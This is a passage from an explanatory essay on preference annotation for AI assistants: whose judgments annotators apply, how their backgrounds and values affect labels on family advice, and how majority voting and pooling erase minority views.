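But they may suit some norms better than others. Suppose an annotator thinks the eldest child should stay partly for the family's honour. It is unclear whether that annotator should count the neighbours' opinion as part of their own view or leave it out as something "others might value". An annotator who cares only about the child's independence does not face this difficulty.

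Other developers have asked annotators to apply rules. Coyne cites a 2022 project at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which annotators checked answers against rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". An annotator applying that rule to Answer C would have to decide whether settling who pays for the parents' care counts as financial advice, and their beliefs about eldest children would be irrelevant. Rules make annotators more consistent but, like rubrics, leave the contested judgment to whoever writes them.

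Instructions can leave it unclear whose standards annotators should apply. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and they could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Coyne points out that an annotator could take "harmless" to mean harmless by the company's standards, by the community's or by their own. Suppose two annotators both think the parents would be harmed if the child left. One marks Answer B as better, while the other marks Answer A because they expect OpenAI to prefer it. Their labels differ because they interpret the task differently, even though they agree about the family.

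### Coyne's three models

Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear what an annotator's judgment is for, and distinguishes three possibilities. Under the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. Under the evidence model, annotators help the designers learn a fact or what a community believes. Under the authority model, annotators are like a small legislature. They help decide how the assistant should behave, and their decision counts because they represent the public.

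The table applies these models to the eldest child's question, with the two kinds of evidence on separate rows.

| Model | Whom to recruit | What to ask | If an annotator disagrees with the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits our policy on family advice? | The designers may overrule the annotator |
| Evidence about facts | People who know about visas, pensions or care | Given what you know, are this answer's claims true? | One side is mistaken, and the designers have reason to check |
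| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Which answer would people in your community accept? | The designers learn how opinion is divided |
| Authority | A randomly chosen, representative group | As a representative of the public, which answer should the assistant give? | The designers have reason to follow the group's decision |

An annotator who believes the eldest child should stay could give three different responses without changing her mind. Under the extension model, she should mark A as better if the company's policy favours personal choice. If her neighbours mostly prefer to negotiate, she should report C as the community's view. She would mark B, the answer she believes in, only under the authority model. A developer could not interpret her label without knowing which question she had answered.

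The choice of model also affects how a developer should check the labels. Comparing them with the designers' own answers makes sense under the extension model but defeats the purpose of the authority model, because annotators selected for agreeing with the designers can't represent anyone else. Agreement between annotators is a reasonable test for claims about visas, but a poor one when the aim is to learn how a divided community thinks.

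According to Coyne, the right model depends on what would make an answer correct. The evidence model suits factual claims. It also suits questions about what a community finds offensive, because the community's views determine the answer. When reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard can settle the question, Coyne recommends the extension or authority model. What an eldest child owes ageing parents seems to be such a question. Someone who regards filial duty as a moral fact would disagree, and would want annotators with moral insight instead of a representative group.

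Extension can be defended even on contested questions because it leaves the company clearly responsible for the advice, but it also lets a few designers decide what millions of users hear about their parents. Authority would make the decision more legitimate, but only if it is clear which public the annotators represent. In the eldest child's case, the parents live in one country and the job is in another, and a representative group from either might reasonably claim a say.

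Coyne also warns against presenting one model as another. For example, a company might remove annotators who disagreed with its staff, then announce that members of the public had shaped its assistant's advice. It would appear to share responsibility for the advice while keeping control over it.

Coyne mainly recommends dividing the task. People who know about immigration and elder care could check an answer's facts, and a representative group could judge what it says about duty. This would stop a single label from mixing factual errors with contested judgments. It would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much a factual error should count against advice that most of the group supports.

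### What a positionality statement can show

Even people who answer the same question notice different things, depending on their background and social position. González Barman and colleagues give an example from the study of primates. Researchers used to explain primate hierarchies mainly by what the males did, and recognized the females' active role only when more women entered the field.

Something similar could happen with the eldest child's question. A younger brother who stayed at home may see that Answer A leaves the siblings responsible for care they can't provide. A father who depends on his children may doubt the parents' claim that they will manage, because he has said the same thing himself. Someone who once gave up a job abroad may notice that Answer B leaves out what the child would lose.

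González Barman and colleagues add that individual annotators need not be balanced, because several people who each take a clear position can together produce a balanced assistant. On this view, a developer has no reason to reject the father for being partial, as long as others in the group are partial in different ways.

Social scientists sometimes publish a positionality statement, a short account of their own background and how it relates to what they study. An annotator could write, for example, "I am the eldest of four. I have worked abroad for nine years and pay for my mother's carer." A record of age, gender and country would not show this experience. A developer could also check a whole group's statements for gaps. If nobody judging the question had ever looked after an elderly parent, the developer could recruit someone who had.

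Readers can't tell from a statement how its writer will judge a particular answer. The woman who pays for her mother's carer might prefer A because the arrangement has worked, or B because she regrets it. Her statement also doesn't prove that her experience caused her choice. She may leave out what matters most because it is private or because she hasn't recognised its influence. A statement detailed enough to be useful could also identify her, which is why Meta instructed annotators to leave out identifying information.

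General statements of values are even less informative. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM participants to describe their core beliefs and guiding principles in their own words, and common themes were honesty, hard work and empathy. People could have written that whether they would tell the eldest child to go or to stay. Such statements are therefore more useful for finding out who is missing from a group than for predicting or correcting anyone's labels.

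The people who write the instructions and choose the prompts also have positions. A statement of those positions might be more useful than one from any single annotator, because their choices affect every label.

### A survey of 15,000 people and 21 models

Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models' answers vary as much as people's preferences. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the same five countries. These samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the United States. They were separate from the dataset's 3,603 annotators.

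The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, writing help and personal advice. Each participant saw 20 of them and chose a favourite from four short answers to each. One answer was the default from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the other three to express two opposing values and a balance between them.

For 70% of the prompts, the opposing values came from the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, two axes that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, ties between parents and children, and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy, tolerance and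 a say in public decisions.

A traditional answer scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular-rational one 1. The other dimension worked the same way, with survival at 0 and self-expression at 1. A participant's position on each dimension was the average score of the answers they chose. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used another model to place each answer relative to the balanced one.

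People's scores varied widely in every country. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The other 59% chose answers that were, on average, more traditional or more concerned with survival than those of any model.

The 41% figure should not be read as the share of people whom current models satisfy, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer. People chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, so many evidently liked it. The researchers excluded these cases because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, and including it gave those values two of the four options.

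The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions. If they chose the default for 61% of those, their position on each dimension was based on about three choices. An average of three choices varies a good deal by chance, so part of the spread between people is probably noise. When the researchers included the default choices, scores shifted towards self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational.

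The two dimensions did not explain differences between countries on these prompts, although Inglehart and Welzel had found that the dimensions distinguish countries well in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their topics were too ordinary. The original survey includes questions about God, abortion and national pride, while their prompts were about dinner and public speaking. Countries may still disagree about families, since an American and an Indian could want the same kind of help with a speech but have different views of an eldest child's duty. Even so, the finding shows that a developer can't assume that annotators from one country share the same values.

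### "Help me talk to my mom"

One of the 60 prompts read "Help me talk to my mom". The traditional answer recommends respect and deference, says a mother deserves "obedience and gratitude", and advises against confrontation. The balanced answer suggests being honest about one's feelings while respecting her perspective, and using sentences that begin with "I" to avoid blaming her. The secular-rational answer treats the conversation as a problem to solve together by gathering information and evaluating solutions. Llama's default answer also recommends calm, respect and "I" sentences, and then asks what the conversation is about.

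This is a useful test of family advice, but participants could choose among these four answers for several reasons. The traditional answer combines obedience, gratitude and avoiding conflict, so someone who wants to keep the peace but doesn't believe in obeying their mother has to accept all three or choose another answer. People might reject the secular-rational answer because it sounds as cold as a business meeting. The balanced and default answers give almost the same advice, so a participant choosing between them might just have liked being asked a question.

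The scale is also coarse. It puts parent-child ties and deference to authority at the same traditional pole, so an answer praising a daughter who drives her father to dialysis against his wishes would be hard to place. The prompt doesn't mention a disagreement, so participants had to imagine one, and they may have pictured very different mothers.

### A preference that no label can record

In the survey, the researchers always included a traditional answer when a prompt tested that dimension. Ordinary preference datasets may not include one. Developers usually generate the candidate answers by temperature sampling, in which a model writes several answers to one prompt independently, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely word. Zhang and colleagues looked at sets of four answers, the most that annotators usually see. On average across models, only 15% of the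 sets contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% at least one survival answer.

Suppose the model offers these two answers to the eldest child's question:

- A1: take the job and send money home every month.
- A2: take the job and fly back every few months.

An annotator who believes the child should stay might mark A1 as better because the parents need the money. The Bradley-Terry formula uses this label to adjust the difference between the scores of A1 and A2. The score of Answer B, r_B, doesn't appear in the calculation, so its value doesn't affect the error. If a thousand annotators who believed in B chose A1 for this reason, their labels would be identical to those of a thousand people who wanted the child to leave and preferred money to visits. Recruiting more annotators who believe in B would therefore not help.

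The labels may even work against people who think the child should stay, because training on their choices makes answers like A1 more likely and so teaches the assistant a better way to recommend leaving. The reward model will still score B if it ever receives B as input, but that score will come from patterns in other prompts.

Some interfaces record a little more. PRISM participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so someone who believed in B could have put both answers near the bottom. That person could also have written afterwards that an option was missing. A developer who converts the scores into preferred and rejected answers discards both the low scores and the comment.

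### Asking for four different answers at once

Generating more answers independently is an inefficient way to fill the gap. If 15% of sets of four contain a traditional answer, a developer would need at least 23 answers per set for 60% of sets to contain one, and no annotator can compare 23 answers carefully. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help either, because answers can differ in wording but express the same values.

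Zhang and colleagues instead use negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. They asked one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values". Because the model writes the four together, it can make each one differ from those before it. The instruction doesn't name any particular values, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

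For the eldest child's question, such a set might contain A, B, C and an unplanned answer, such as moving the parents abroad too. But 40% of the sets still had no traditional answer, so the method makes B more likely to appear without guaranteeing it. The judging model's classifications matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 84% of the time for the traditional dimension and 88% to 91% for survival.

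The researchers also tested whether the new candidates changed what a model could learn. To imitate an annotator with completely consistent preferences, they took prompts from PRISM and had a judging model always choose the answer closest to one value, for example the most traditional answer. They trained two Llama models on those choices and measured how often each trained model's answers were more traditional than the original model's, where 50% would mean no change.

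Consistent labels had little effect when the candidate answers were too alike. With direct preference optimisation, the larger model reached 50% when the candidates came from one model, 53% when they came from PRISM's 21 models, and 82% when they came from negatively correlated sampling. Across the fine-tuning methods, no model trained on ordinary candidates passed 65% for traditional or survival values, while models trained on candidates from negatively correlated sampling reached between 70% and 88%.

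The same judging model chose the preferred answers and evaluated the results, so the comparison between sets of candidates is fair, but it doesn't show that people would find the trained models' advice more fitting. The prompts covered many subjects, and the test measured only the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. Zhang and colleagues consider their evidence for the new method weaker than their evidence against the old one.

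A varied set of answers can also contain caricatures. In one test, a model trained towards traditional values answered a question about organic food as if it were a shopper on a tight family budget. When generating answers for Community Alignment, the researchers told the model to avoid openings such as "As a X". Family advice would need similar care, because even an annotator who wanted the eldest child to stay might reject Answer B if it told the child that good children obey.

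Community Alignment is of limited use for studying family conflicts. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so we can see where they disagreed. But the researchers' prepared prompts covered subjects such as travel, writing, goals and careers, and their instructions for generating them excluded mental and emotional health. Family conflicts are more likely to appear in the 27,961 conversations that annotators started with their own questions, but normally only one person judged each conversation.

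Developers can also include a missing answer by letting annotators write it. Zhang and colleagues did this in an exploratory study with about 200 people in each country. Participants could describe another answer if they found none of the prepared ones suitable, and for four further prompts they wrote the response they wanted. An annotator who believed the eldest child should stay could write Answer B, and the developer could show it to the next annotator alongside A.

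## How much an annotator's background explains the label

Developers who recruit annotators by country, age or gender expect people with different backgrounds to choose different answers. Background does have an effect, but it is usually small on average, and nobody has measured it well for family advice. The closest study covers many kinds of personal dilemmas. Most of the stronger statistical evidence comes from studies in which people judged whether text or images were safe or offensive.

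### British and American rankings of nine models

Wang and colleagues reanalysed human judgments that Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had collected for *Language Model Council*, a project in which AI models wrote dilemmas, answered them and ranked one another's answers. The 100 dilemmas were about personal relationships, such as a relative asking for money when the user is already short of it, or housemates repeatedly running out of shared supplies. People recruited online compared pairs of answers and marked the better one. One answer in each pair came from the same reference model, so Wang and colleagues could use the roughly 1,300 comparisons to rank nine models, first for everyone and then for separate groups of annotators.

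The rank of one model, Qwen1.5-110B, differed by up to seven places between UK and US annotators, which is nearly the full length of the ranking.

Chance could have produced much of this gap. Only 26 of the annotators came from the US, while 181 came from the UK. If the Americans made a proportional share of the comparisons, they made about 170, or 21 for each of the eight models that were compared with the reference model. With 21 comparisons, a model with a true win rate of 50% will usually show a rate between 30% and 70%. The AI judges in the same project gave the nine models scores from 27 to 66, so an error of that size could move a model most of the way up or down the list. Zhao and colleagues report even fewer Americans, 14 among the 102 people who passed their quality checks.

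Wang and colleagues suggest that empathy helps explain the gap between the countries. Annotators filled in a questionnaire about how well they understand other people's feelings and how much they share them. Those with high scores favoured Llama-3-70B, and those with low scores favoured Qwen1.5-110B. Wang and colleagues call the UK group the more empathetic one and note that it ranked Qwen1.5-110B lower. In their table, however, Americans scored higher, averaging 3.11 for understanding feelings and 3.18 for sharing them on a five-point scale, compared with 2.89 and 2.94 for the British. If the table is right, the less empathetic group gave a lower rank to the model that less empathetic people otherwise preferred, so empathy cannot account for the difference between the countries.

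The result about empathy itself comes from larger groups, because Wang and colleagues split all the annotators at the median. Llama-3-70B came fifth overall but first or second among highly empathetic annotators. Annotators called its answer emotionally intelligent in 82% of its evaluations, compared with 58% for Qwen1.5-110B. In the examples Wang and colleagues discuss, Llama-3-70B spent nearly half of its answer on sympathy before giving any advice, while Qwen1.5-110B moved quickly to things the user could say or do.

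The study mainly concerns tone. It did not measure family norms, and each model's rank is an average across all the dilemmas. An American who thinks the eldest child may leave and a Briton who thinks the child must stay could rank the nine models identically if both like warm answers.

### Separating the item, the annotator and the group

With 26 people, two or three harsh judges can look like a national trait. Multilevel regression is a statistical method for keeping the two apart. It treats each rating as a sum:

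H_ij = β₀ + v_j + u_i + β_g + ε_ij

H_ij is the rating that annotator i gives to item j, and β₀ is the overall average. The item effect, v_j, is how much higher or lower than average people rate that item. The annotator effect, u_i, is how generous or harsh that person is across all items. The group effect, β_g, is a shift shared by everyone in the annotator's group, such as a country or an age band. The residual, ε_ij, is whatever remains.

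Suppose annotators score answers to family questions from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. People generally like Answer B, which adds 10 points. One annotator is harsh, which subtracts 8, and her group tends to score a little higher, which adds 3. The sum is 55. If she gives B a 60, these effects leave 5 points unexplained.

Researchers assume that the annotator effects in the model follow a bell curve centered on zero. They estimate the curve's variance, a measure of its width, once without the group effect in the model and once with it. If group membership matters, some of the apparent differences between individuals are differences between groups, so the variance left between annotators shrinks when the group effect is included. The size of this drop measures how much of that variance the group explains.

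Preference labels have two outcomes instead of a score, so researchers use the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the same sum into a probability. They would first have to code each pair, for instance so that the probability always refers to choosing the answer that gives the family more say. Otherwise the annotator effect would only measure a habit of picking the answer on the left. The Bradley-Terry formula keeps only the item effect, r_A − r_B.

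### Eight safety datasets

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) used this method in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets and found only eight that recorded both the annotators' demographics and where they came from. None of the eight is a dataset of family advice, although PRISM includes conversations that participants chose to have about their families.

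The researchers then sorted annotators into cultural zones, which are groups of countries with similar values in the World Values Survey and some shared history or religion. When a dataset listed several countries for one person, they preferred the country of birth or longest residence to the current one, because a recent migrant may not have adopted local values.

Adding age, gender and ethnicity to a model with only item and annotator effects improved its fit in six of the eight datasets and reduced the variance between annotators by 5.25% on average. Adding cultural zone instead improved the fit in six datasets and reduced the variance by an average of 5.08%. Adding cultural zone to a model that already included these demographics also improved the fit in six datasets, with an average reduction of 4.6%.

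The table gives this last result for each dataset, along with the share of items that only one part of the world judged unsafe.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Drop in annotator variance from adding cultural zone to demographics | Items unsafe to one cultural quadrant only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 18.5% | No shared items to compare |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 6.5% | 13.1% |
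| D3 | Offensiveness of text | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| Severity | How serious harmful topics are | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 2.1%, not significant | 11.1% (1 item of 9) |
| CREHate | Toxicity of text | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| PRISM | Safety of the annotator's own chatbot conversation | 1.1% | No shared items to compare |
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | None | 13.9% |

A 5% drop in variance is small. If annotators' personal effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, the drop reduces it only to about 9.7. If the annotators came from two groups of equal size, the group averages would be about 4.5 points apart. A random member of the higher group would then be more generous than a random member of the lower group about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

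The average also depends heavily on CulturalFrames. In that dataset, annotators from each culture judged their own set of images, so the model cannot cleanly separate how harshly a culture judges from how offensive its images are. The other seven datasets average 2.7%. In PRISM, where the task is closest to judging advice, the figure is 1.1%.

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether culture changes the effect of age, gender or ethnicity. They found such a change only in D3, the largest dataset, with about 4,300 annotators. D3 was also the only dataset to balance age and gender within each zone, so the others may have been too uneven to reveal it. Such an effect is plausible for family advice, because older annotators might side with the parents in one country and with the child in another.

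### How a small average can hide large differences

The regression estimates one effect for each cultural zone and applies it to every item. It therefore misses disagreements that run in opposite directions.

Suppose two groups score answers to 100 questions and agree on 90 of them. The first group scores the answer 40 points higher than the second on five of the others, and 40 points lower on the remaining five. The average difference, and therefore the group effect, is zero despite these ten sharp disagreements. If all ten differences ran in the same direction, the average would still be only 4 points. A developer looking at that average might decide that culture hardly matters, even though the eldest child's question could be one of the ten.

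Researchers can add a term for how each group responds to each item, but they need many annotators from every group on the same items to estimate it. Saakyan and colleagues took a simpler approach and counted the items on which cultures reached different verdicts. They divided countries into four quadrants according to whether they lean traditional or secular and towards survival or self-expression. For each item, they estimated the probability H that most people in a quadrant would call it unsafe. They then calculated, for each quadrant q:

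S_q = H_q × the product of (1 − H) over the other quadrants

S_q is the probability that quadrant q would judge an item unsafe while the other quadrants judged it safe. Saakyan and colleagues called an item culturally sensitive if S_q was above 0.5 for one quadrant. About 10% of items in most datasets met this definition.

On some items, annotators from different cultures disagree sharply. One item in D3 is a comment attacking the Catholic Church. All five annotators from traditional, self-expressive countries found it offensive, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. An item in CREHate congratulates Uganda on fighting homosexuality. Eleven of the 15 annotators from secular, self-expressive countries judged it harmful, compared with one of the five from secular countries that lean towards survival values.

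Across DIVE, DICES-990 and D3, annotators from countries with traditional, survival-oriented values were the only group to object to 481 of the 738 sensitive items. A developer with no annotators from those countries would have recorded these 481 items as safe.

Still, a threshold of 0.5 is low. If two of three annotators in one quadrant call an item unsafe and all three in another call it safe, S_q is 0.64 and the item counts as sensitive. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7, the share of sensitive items fell to about 3%. An item that divides people evenly in every quadrant can also fall just above the line in one quadrant and just below it in the others by chance.

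Cultural zone explained nothing on average in DIVE once the model included demographics, yet DIVE had the highest share of sensitive items. The cultures may have disagreed about particular images in ways that cancelled out, or many of those images may have been close calls.

In the 2026 study about a cousin's marriage, country and choice of advice were closely linked. This is the strongest sign that background can have a large effect on a single family-advice question. It is compatible with the small average effects in the safety datasets, because a regression over hundreds of mixed questions would dilute an effect confined to one.

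Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could stand in for annotators from each quadrant, which could save developers money. They trained two models on the ratings and gave two others only instructions. On D3, which has ratings from all four quadrants, the models did not consistently beat a rule that labels everything unsafe. All four models were small, so the strongest current ones might do better.

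Models were slightly more useful for finding the items on which cultures disagree. The better of two trained models scored 0.72 at telling sensitive items from unanimously safe ones, where 1 is perfect and flagging every item would score 0.67. A developer could use such a model to decide which family questions to send to a more varied group of annotators, but it would miss many of the sensitive ones.

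### Why country is a poor proxy for family norms

Quadrants and zones are especially crude for family questions. On the Inglehart-Welzel map, strong ties between parents and children belong to the traditional pole, but Confucian societies such as China and Japan are towards the secular one. A developer who searched the traditional quadrants for annotators who believe in filial piety would miss the Confucian societies where the concept developed. Saakyan and colleagues warn that a quadrant can also combine very different countries, such as those in the Confucian and Orthodox European zones. Values also varied widely within each of the five countries surveyed for Community Alignment.

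Another advice study found almost no difference between groups. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 short requests for advice, each with two possible actions, and asked ten annotators which was preferable. In one request, a colleague is spreading lies about the user, who could confront the colleague or let it go. The requests covered empathy, control of emotions, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and were not specifically about families.

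American and English annotators both chose the assertive action 49% of the time and the empathetic action 42% of the time. The largest gap between them was 4 percentage points, on controlling emotions. Men and women differed by 2 points at most. The clearest difference by age was that annotators under 35 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% for older groups.

This finding comes from nearly the same two countries and from more than 20,000 choices, so it is a reason to doubt the seven-place gap in Wang and colleagues' ranking. It is weak evidence about countries further apart, because few of the 550 annotators came from other countries. The percentages are also averages over hundreds of scenarios for each trait, so opposite differences could again have cancelled out. For example, assertiveness included both challenging authority and admitting fault, and a deferential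 annotator might reject the first and welcome the second.

Groups can also differ on average even when knowing someone's group does little to predict their label. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) used a multilevel regression to analyze 262 people's ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Black annotators scored the same comments 0.18 points higher than the comparison group, and Hispanic annotators scored them 0.41 points lower. Women did not differ significantly from men.

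Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) included the same ratings in *Beyond Demographics*, along with four other tasks such as judging the politeness of emails and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained a language model to predict each annotator's ratings from the text alone. Predictions improved when the model also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education. They improved much more when it instead received an identification number for each annotator, and adding demographics to the number did not improve them further.

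Demographics did not help the model at all with annotators who were not in its training data. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the earlier gain mostly to people with a unique combination of characteristics. If only one annotator in the dataset is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a doctorate, that description identifies her, and the model learns her personal habits rather than anything that would apply to other Hispanic women.

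*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports a more positive result. Adding annotators' demographics improved predictions of their individual ratings by about 10%, and adding their survey answers did the same. None of these rating studies concerned advice.

Annotators' values seem to predict their labels better than their demographics do. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They gave a language model some of an annotator's ratings and had it describe, in ordinary prose, the values that might explain them. A second model used this description, called a value profile, to predict the annotator's other ratings. Value profiles predicted ratings better than demographics did in four of the five datasets that recorded demographics. One of the four was a set of chat preferences from PRISM, but that result is noisy because it rests on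 only about 8,000 ratings. The exception among the five was a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation is very informative.

The comparison favours the profiles, because a model wrote them from the annotator's own ratings on the same task. A profile reading "puts duty to relatives before personal ambition" may restate how someone labelled ten family questions, which helps predict the eleventh. Predicting labels from values that people report beforehand is harder. Yao and colleagues found that questionnaire answers about abstract values predicted choices in concrete situations barely better than guessing.

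Profiles could still help a developer decide whom to recruit. Sorensen and colleagues sorted annotators into a few groups with similar profiles, and these groups predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. In a set of chatbot safety ratings, two groups kept 60% of the usable information about individuals. If family advice worked the same way, a developer could look for a few common outlooks on family duty and recruit enough annotators with each, wherever they lived.

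### Labels that express no norm

Some labels have nothing to do with an annotator's values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether people have a preference at all before deciding how to combine their labels. They distinguish four kinds of response, which would look like this for the eldest child's question:

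- Non-attitude: the annotator has no view on what eldest children owe and picks an answer because the task requires one.
- Constructed preference: the annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out, perhaps the word "duty" today and "life-changing" next month.
- Measurement artefact: the annotator misreads the task or clicks the wrong button.
- Genuine preference: the annotator has a view and gives it again when asked in another way.

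Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common inconsistency is by looking for cases where one person had rated two very similar items. They used PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

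They then examined 44 cases in which PRISM participants had given clearly different scores to an identical answer, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. All the inconsistencies about generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, while most of those about value-laden content were constructed preferences. Family conflicts are value-laden, so an annotator who changes their label on the eldest child's question may well see merit in both answers.

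In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority changed its judgment of whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

The effect is large for a routine cleaning step, but unreliable annotators may not account for all of it. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency will tend to keep the strictest judges. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such a filter would produce a better reward model.

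Annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. This suggests that unreliable labels don't come mainly from one kind of person. A developer collecting labels on family advice therefore can't reduce the noise by recruiting fewer people from a certain group, and has no good reason to treat an unusual group's labels as noise.

Consistency checks, however, do not detect differences in how annotators interpret "better." If one annotator always takes it to mean better for the child, and another always takes it to mean better for the whole family, each will repeat their own earlier label when asked again.

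Disagreements also have many ordinary causes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, both general datasets, not counting pairs where everyone was close to indifferent. They read samples of the disagreements and sorted the likely causes into ten categories in four classes. The figures below give the share of disagreements in MultiPref, followed by the share in HelpSteer2. One disagreement could have several causes.

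- Unclear task: the prompt allowed more than one reading (20%, 22%).
- Style: length (38%, 44%), format (20%, 32%), aesthetic taste (14%, 22%) and technical complexity (10%, 10%).
- Refusals: refusing for safety reasons (16%, 0%) or for lack of ability (4%, 4%), refusing at all (5%, 4%), and how to word a refusal (20%, 0%).
- Errors: false claims or broken output (14%, 24%).

No category covers family or cultural norms, perhaps because the datasets consist mostly of general requests to chatbots, few of which raised them. The researchers also inferred the causes themselves, so they could have classified a dispute about filial duty as an unclear task. But length was the most common cause in both datasets, and it would be a problem for family advice too. Answer C, which settles several matters before the child decides, will usually be longer than A or B, so annotators who disagree about C may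 be disagreeing about its length.

### A test for the eldest child's question

A researcher could combine four checks to find out how much of the disagreement about the eldest child comes from family norms. Annotators would first compare answers A and B, A and C, and B and C. The three answers should be equally long and warm, so that annotators don't choose between them based on style.

The first check is to show annotators the same pairs again about a month later, with the answers' positions swapped. Zhao and colleagues similarly repeated two dilemmas, and removed people who contradicted themselves. A study of norms should keep those people and mark them as unsure, because uncertainty about what one owes one's parents is also a finding.

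The second check is to change the question in two ways. One version changes only the wording, for instance from "support" to "look after". The other changes a relevant fact by saying that the younger siblings can cope without the eldest. Someone with a settled view should give the same answer when only the wording changes. They may reasonably change their answer when the fact changes, and if they don't, their norm is probably about the eldest child's role rather than the parents' needs.

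Third, annotators would explain each choice in a sentence or two, and coders who didn't know the annotators' backgrounds would sort the reasons into obligation, deference, honour, personal choice, facts and style. This would show, for instance, which annotators chose A out of family obligation.

Finally, the researcher would measure family norms directly, on a different day so that the questions didn't influence the labels. The case of the shop would test deference, the curious neighbour would test honour, and the dialysis trips would test obligation. Jeripity Venkata's audit includes a user whose family says that seeing a therapist would bring shame on them, which would test whether a concern for honour carries over to a different conflict.

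The table shows what each explanation of a label for B over A predicts.

| Why the annotator marked B | Same pair a month later | Surface rewording | Reason given | Answers on family norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the eldest child should stay | B again | B again | Duty to the parents | Strong obligation |
| Has no view | A or B | A or B | Vague or missing | Unrelated to the choice |
| Formed a view from what stood out | Often changes | Often changes | A detail in the prompt | Mixed |
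| Preferred B's style | B again | B again, unless the styles change | Tone or length | Unrelated to the choice |
| Thought the task was to report what most people would accept | B again | B again | What others would think | May favour leaving |

The researcher could then put the norm scores into a multilevel regression. The probability that annotator i chooses the answer in which the child stays, on pair j, would be:

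P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + v_j + u_i + β_N N_i + β_g)))

N_i is the annotator's score for family obligation, β_N is how strongly that score affects the choice, and β_g is the effect of the annotator's country. Scores for deference and honour would enter the model the same way. Fitting the model with country alone, then with norms alone, then with both would show whether country or norms reduce the variance between annotators more.

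Such a study would need far more people than the 26 Americans in Wang and colleagues' data. A researcher would need about 390 people from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 60% of one country's annotators choose B and 50% of the other's do. If the effect of country vanished once the statistical model included norms, developers could ask annotators about families rather than use nationality as a stand-in for their norms. If the effect remained, the researcher would have to look for other differences between the groups, such as the language they worked in or how they understood the instructions.

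## How combining labels removes minority judgments

Even after confirming that annotators disagree about the eldest child's question because of their beliefs about families, a developer has to combine their labels into one score for each answer to train an assistant. This step can remove the minority's judgment almost completely. The evidence for this is largely mathematical, and the experiments cover safety ratings, hate speech and general chat, not family advice.

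### Pooling a divided group

All the numbers in the worked examples below are invented. In this pool of annotators, 70% put the child's freedom first and choose A (take the job) over B (stay) with probability 0.8. The other 30% believe in family obligation and choose A with probability 0.1. The share of all labels that favour A is therefore:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this share gives a reward gap, r_A − r_B, of ln(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36. Fitting the two groups separately would give gaps of 1.39 for the majority and −2.20 for the minority. The pooled scores describe a person who slightly prefers A, but the pool contains no such person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical" user.

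Many developers take a majority vote of annotators' labels before training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats preference training as a kind of voting, notes that this is common in prominent projects. If five annotators drawn at random from the invented pool vote on A and B, A wins about 67% of the time. Training only on the winners widens the gap between A and B from 0.36 to 0.69.

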